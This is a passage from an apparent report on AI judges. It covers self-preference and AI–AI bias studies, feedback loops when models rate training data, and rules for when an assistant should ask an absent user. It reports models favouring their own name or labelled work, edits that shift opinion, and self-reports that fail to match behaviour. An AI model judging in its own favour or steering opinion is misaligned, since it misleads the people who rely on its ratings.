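*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly models favour AI-written text. It used descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Models wrote their own version of each text, then compared the human and AI versions, in both orders, and recommended one of the two items. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, also chose between versions without knowing who had written them, and could say they had no preference.

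| Subject of the text | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People chose GPT-4's version more than half the time for papers and films, so some of the models' preference may reflect quality. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the difference between how often the models chose it and how often people did, which is 53 points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. When GPT-3.5 wrote the texts, the difference was 37 points for products and 11 for papers, and there was none for films. The models are old and the human sample is very small, so these figures are rough.

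Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the models were not told who had written each text, so they may have been responding to something other than AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept that the cause may be a style typical of AI writing, but answer that writing style is not evidence that a product is better. Either way, the charity should give less weight to a model's preference for a model-written draft.

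### A preference for its own name

A model used as a judge may also favour its own name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports 72 experiments with eight models and about 41,000 queries. In one, models paired each word in a list with one of two model names. On its public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with good words and a rival's with bad ones at least 90 per cent of the time. The preference disappeared through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o was not told which model it was. It returned when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it that it was a rival.

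When the researchers asked for advice, the models' ratings again favoured the option linked to their assigned identity, 65.6 per cent of the time. In one story, an executive wanted an opinion of a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. Other stories were about security software and a medical chatbot, each running on a named model. Most differences in ratings were under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but telling the models to be neutral barely reduced them.

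Newer models still favour work labelled as their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 of 200 ready-made ingredients for a story. The models then rated one another's selections. Because they had written nothing, they could not recognise their own style. They rated a set between 0.29 and 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

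Without labels, Chae and colleagues found no preference for the model's own selections once they allowed for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. They had to leave out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Much of the self-preference in earlier studies may also come from poor judging. Those studies counted it as bias when a model preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one, but a model that can't solve a problem may prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's. On average, this explained 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

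Some self-preference may remain when the answers are in the models' own words. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured their own model's answers to medical questions, and neither the quality of the answers nor information about who wrote them explained the preference. It is sensible to remove all names and never let a model judge its own draft. Using another model from the same family as the judge only partly solves the problem, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured answers from models in their own family.

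### When ratings train the next model

When a developer trains a new model on ratings from an older one, the new model's leanings partly reflect the old model's, so agreement between the two is not new evidence about people. Suppose the old model names the majority's choice 86 per cent of the time. If it picks A, the likelihood ratio in favour of a majority for A is about 6. The new model repeats the old one's pick 95 per cent of the time, whatever people want. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, and the probability that most people prefer A stays at 86 per cent. Somebody who treated the two picks as independent evidence would multiply 6 by 6 and wrongly put that probability at 97 per cent.

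Models can agree with one another more closely than people do. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, agreement was 0.82 among three model judges and 0.69 among three people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, whereas human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A developer who checked the description only against the model judges' ratings would have wrongly concluded that it was accurate.

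The loop can also enlarge a mistake. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer A to B, but only 48 per cent of the people who rate replies for the first model do. Each model then supplies the ratings for the next. Assume that every new model starts out equally likely to choose A or B, and that training makes its odds of choosing A the square of the raters' odds. This is a mild assumption, since the standard formula with a common setting raises the odds to the tenth power. The last column shows what happens if people chosen at random supply half the ratings from the second model onwards.

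| Model | Chance of choosing A, with ratings only from the previous model | Chance of choosing A, with half the ratings from people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 46% |
| Second | 42% | 51% |
| Third | 35% | 56% |
| Fourth | 22% | 61% |
| Fifth | 7% | 65% |

Without new human ratings, a small error in the first sample grows until the model almost always picks the less popular option. New ratings make the second model favour the more popular option again, but they don't stop the process from exaggerating how popular it is. If the process continues, the chance of choosing A levels off at about 84 per cent, although only 55 per cent of people prefer A. New human data can therefore keep a model favouring the more popular option, but the developer still needs a survey to find out how divided people are.

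The new data also has to come from people who have not just passed on a model's view. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a small Google model improved posts people had written on several contested topics. Its edits shifted the opinion expressed in the posts on every topic, usually towards support. A developer who collected the edited posts as human writing would feed the model's leaning back into training.

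### Deciding for an absent user

An assistant that sends a letter or books a hotel while its user is away also replaces a human judgment, but here it is one person's judgment that matters. The assistant can guess what the user wants, or it can ask and wait. If the user's answer would settle the matter, it should ask when

chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong > cost of asking

Suppose the charity's director has asked for a letter without saying whether it should be formal, and the assistant knows that 80 per cent of directors would want it to be. If it guesses that this one does, it will be wrong one time in five. A wrong guess means 30 minutes of rewriting for the director, while a question takes one minute. Guessing therefore adds 0.2 × 30, or 6 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the choice were between two fonts, with the same chance of error, and a mistake took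 two minutes to fix, guessing would add 0.4 minutes on average and the assistant should pick one.

| Share of people who want the likelier option | Ask if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 questions |
| 80% | 5 questions |
| 90% | 10 questions |
| 95% | 20 questions |
| 99% | 100 questions |

A survey of every director in the country would not change the decision about the letter, because it would only confirm the 80 per cent figure. The model's own leaning may not change it either. If the leaning had a likelihood ratio of 2 for this director, it would raise the probability from 80 to 89 per cent, and guessing would still waste more than 3 minutes on average. A letter the director wrote last month would probably help more.

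If an assistant can't reach the user, the less popular option is sometimes the better choice. Suppose 80 per cent of users would want the assistant to delete their old drafts. If it deletes them, a user who wanted to keep them loses 100 minutes of work. If it keeps them, a user who wanted them gone loses 5 minutes tidying up. Deleting therefore loses users 0.2 × 100, or 20 minutes on average, and keeping loses them 0.8 × 5, or 4 minutes, so the assistant should keep the drafts.

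The rule makes asking look better than it is when people are unsure of their own preferences. What matters then is how much an answer reduces the chance of a mistake:

(chance that the guess is wrong − chance that the user's answer is wrong) × cost of being wrong > cost of asking

When GPT-5.4 reasoned about the life stories, its choice differed from a given person's 32 per cent of the time. People themselves chose differently about four weeks later 26 per cent of the time. If a user will judge the results of a decision a month from now, asking might reduce the chance of a mistake by only 6 percentage points, and would be worthwhile only if a mistake were about 17 times as bad as having to ask. Under the simpler rule, about three times as bad would be enough. But a director who is about to sign a letter knows how formal it should be today, and may also want something the assistant hadn't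 thought to offer.
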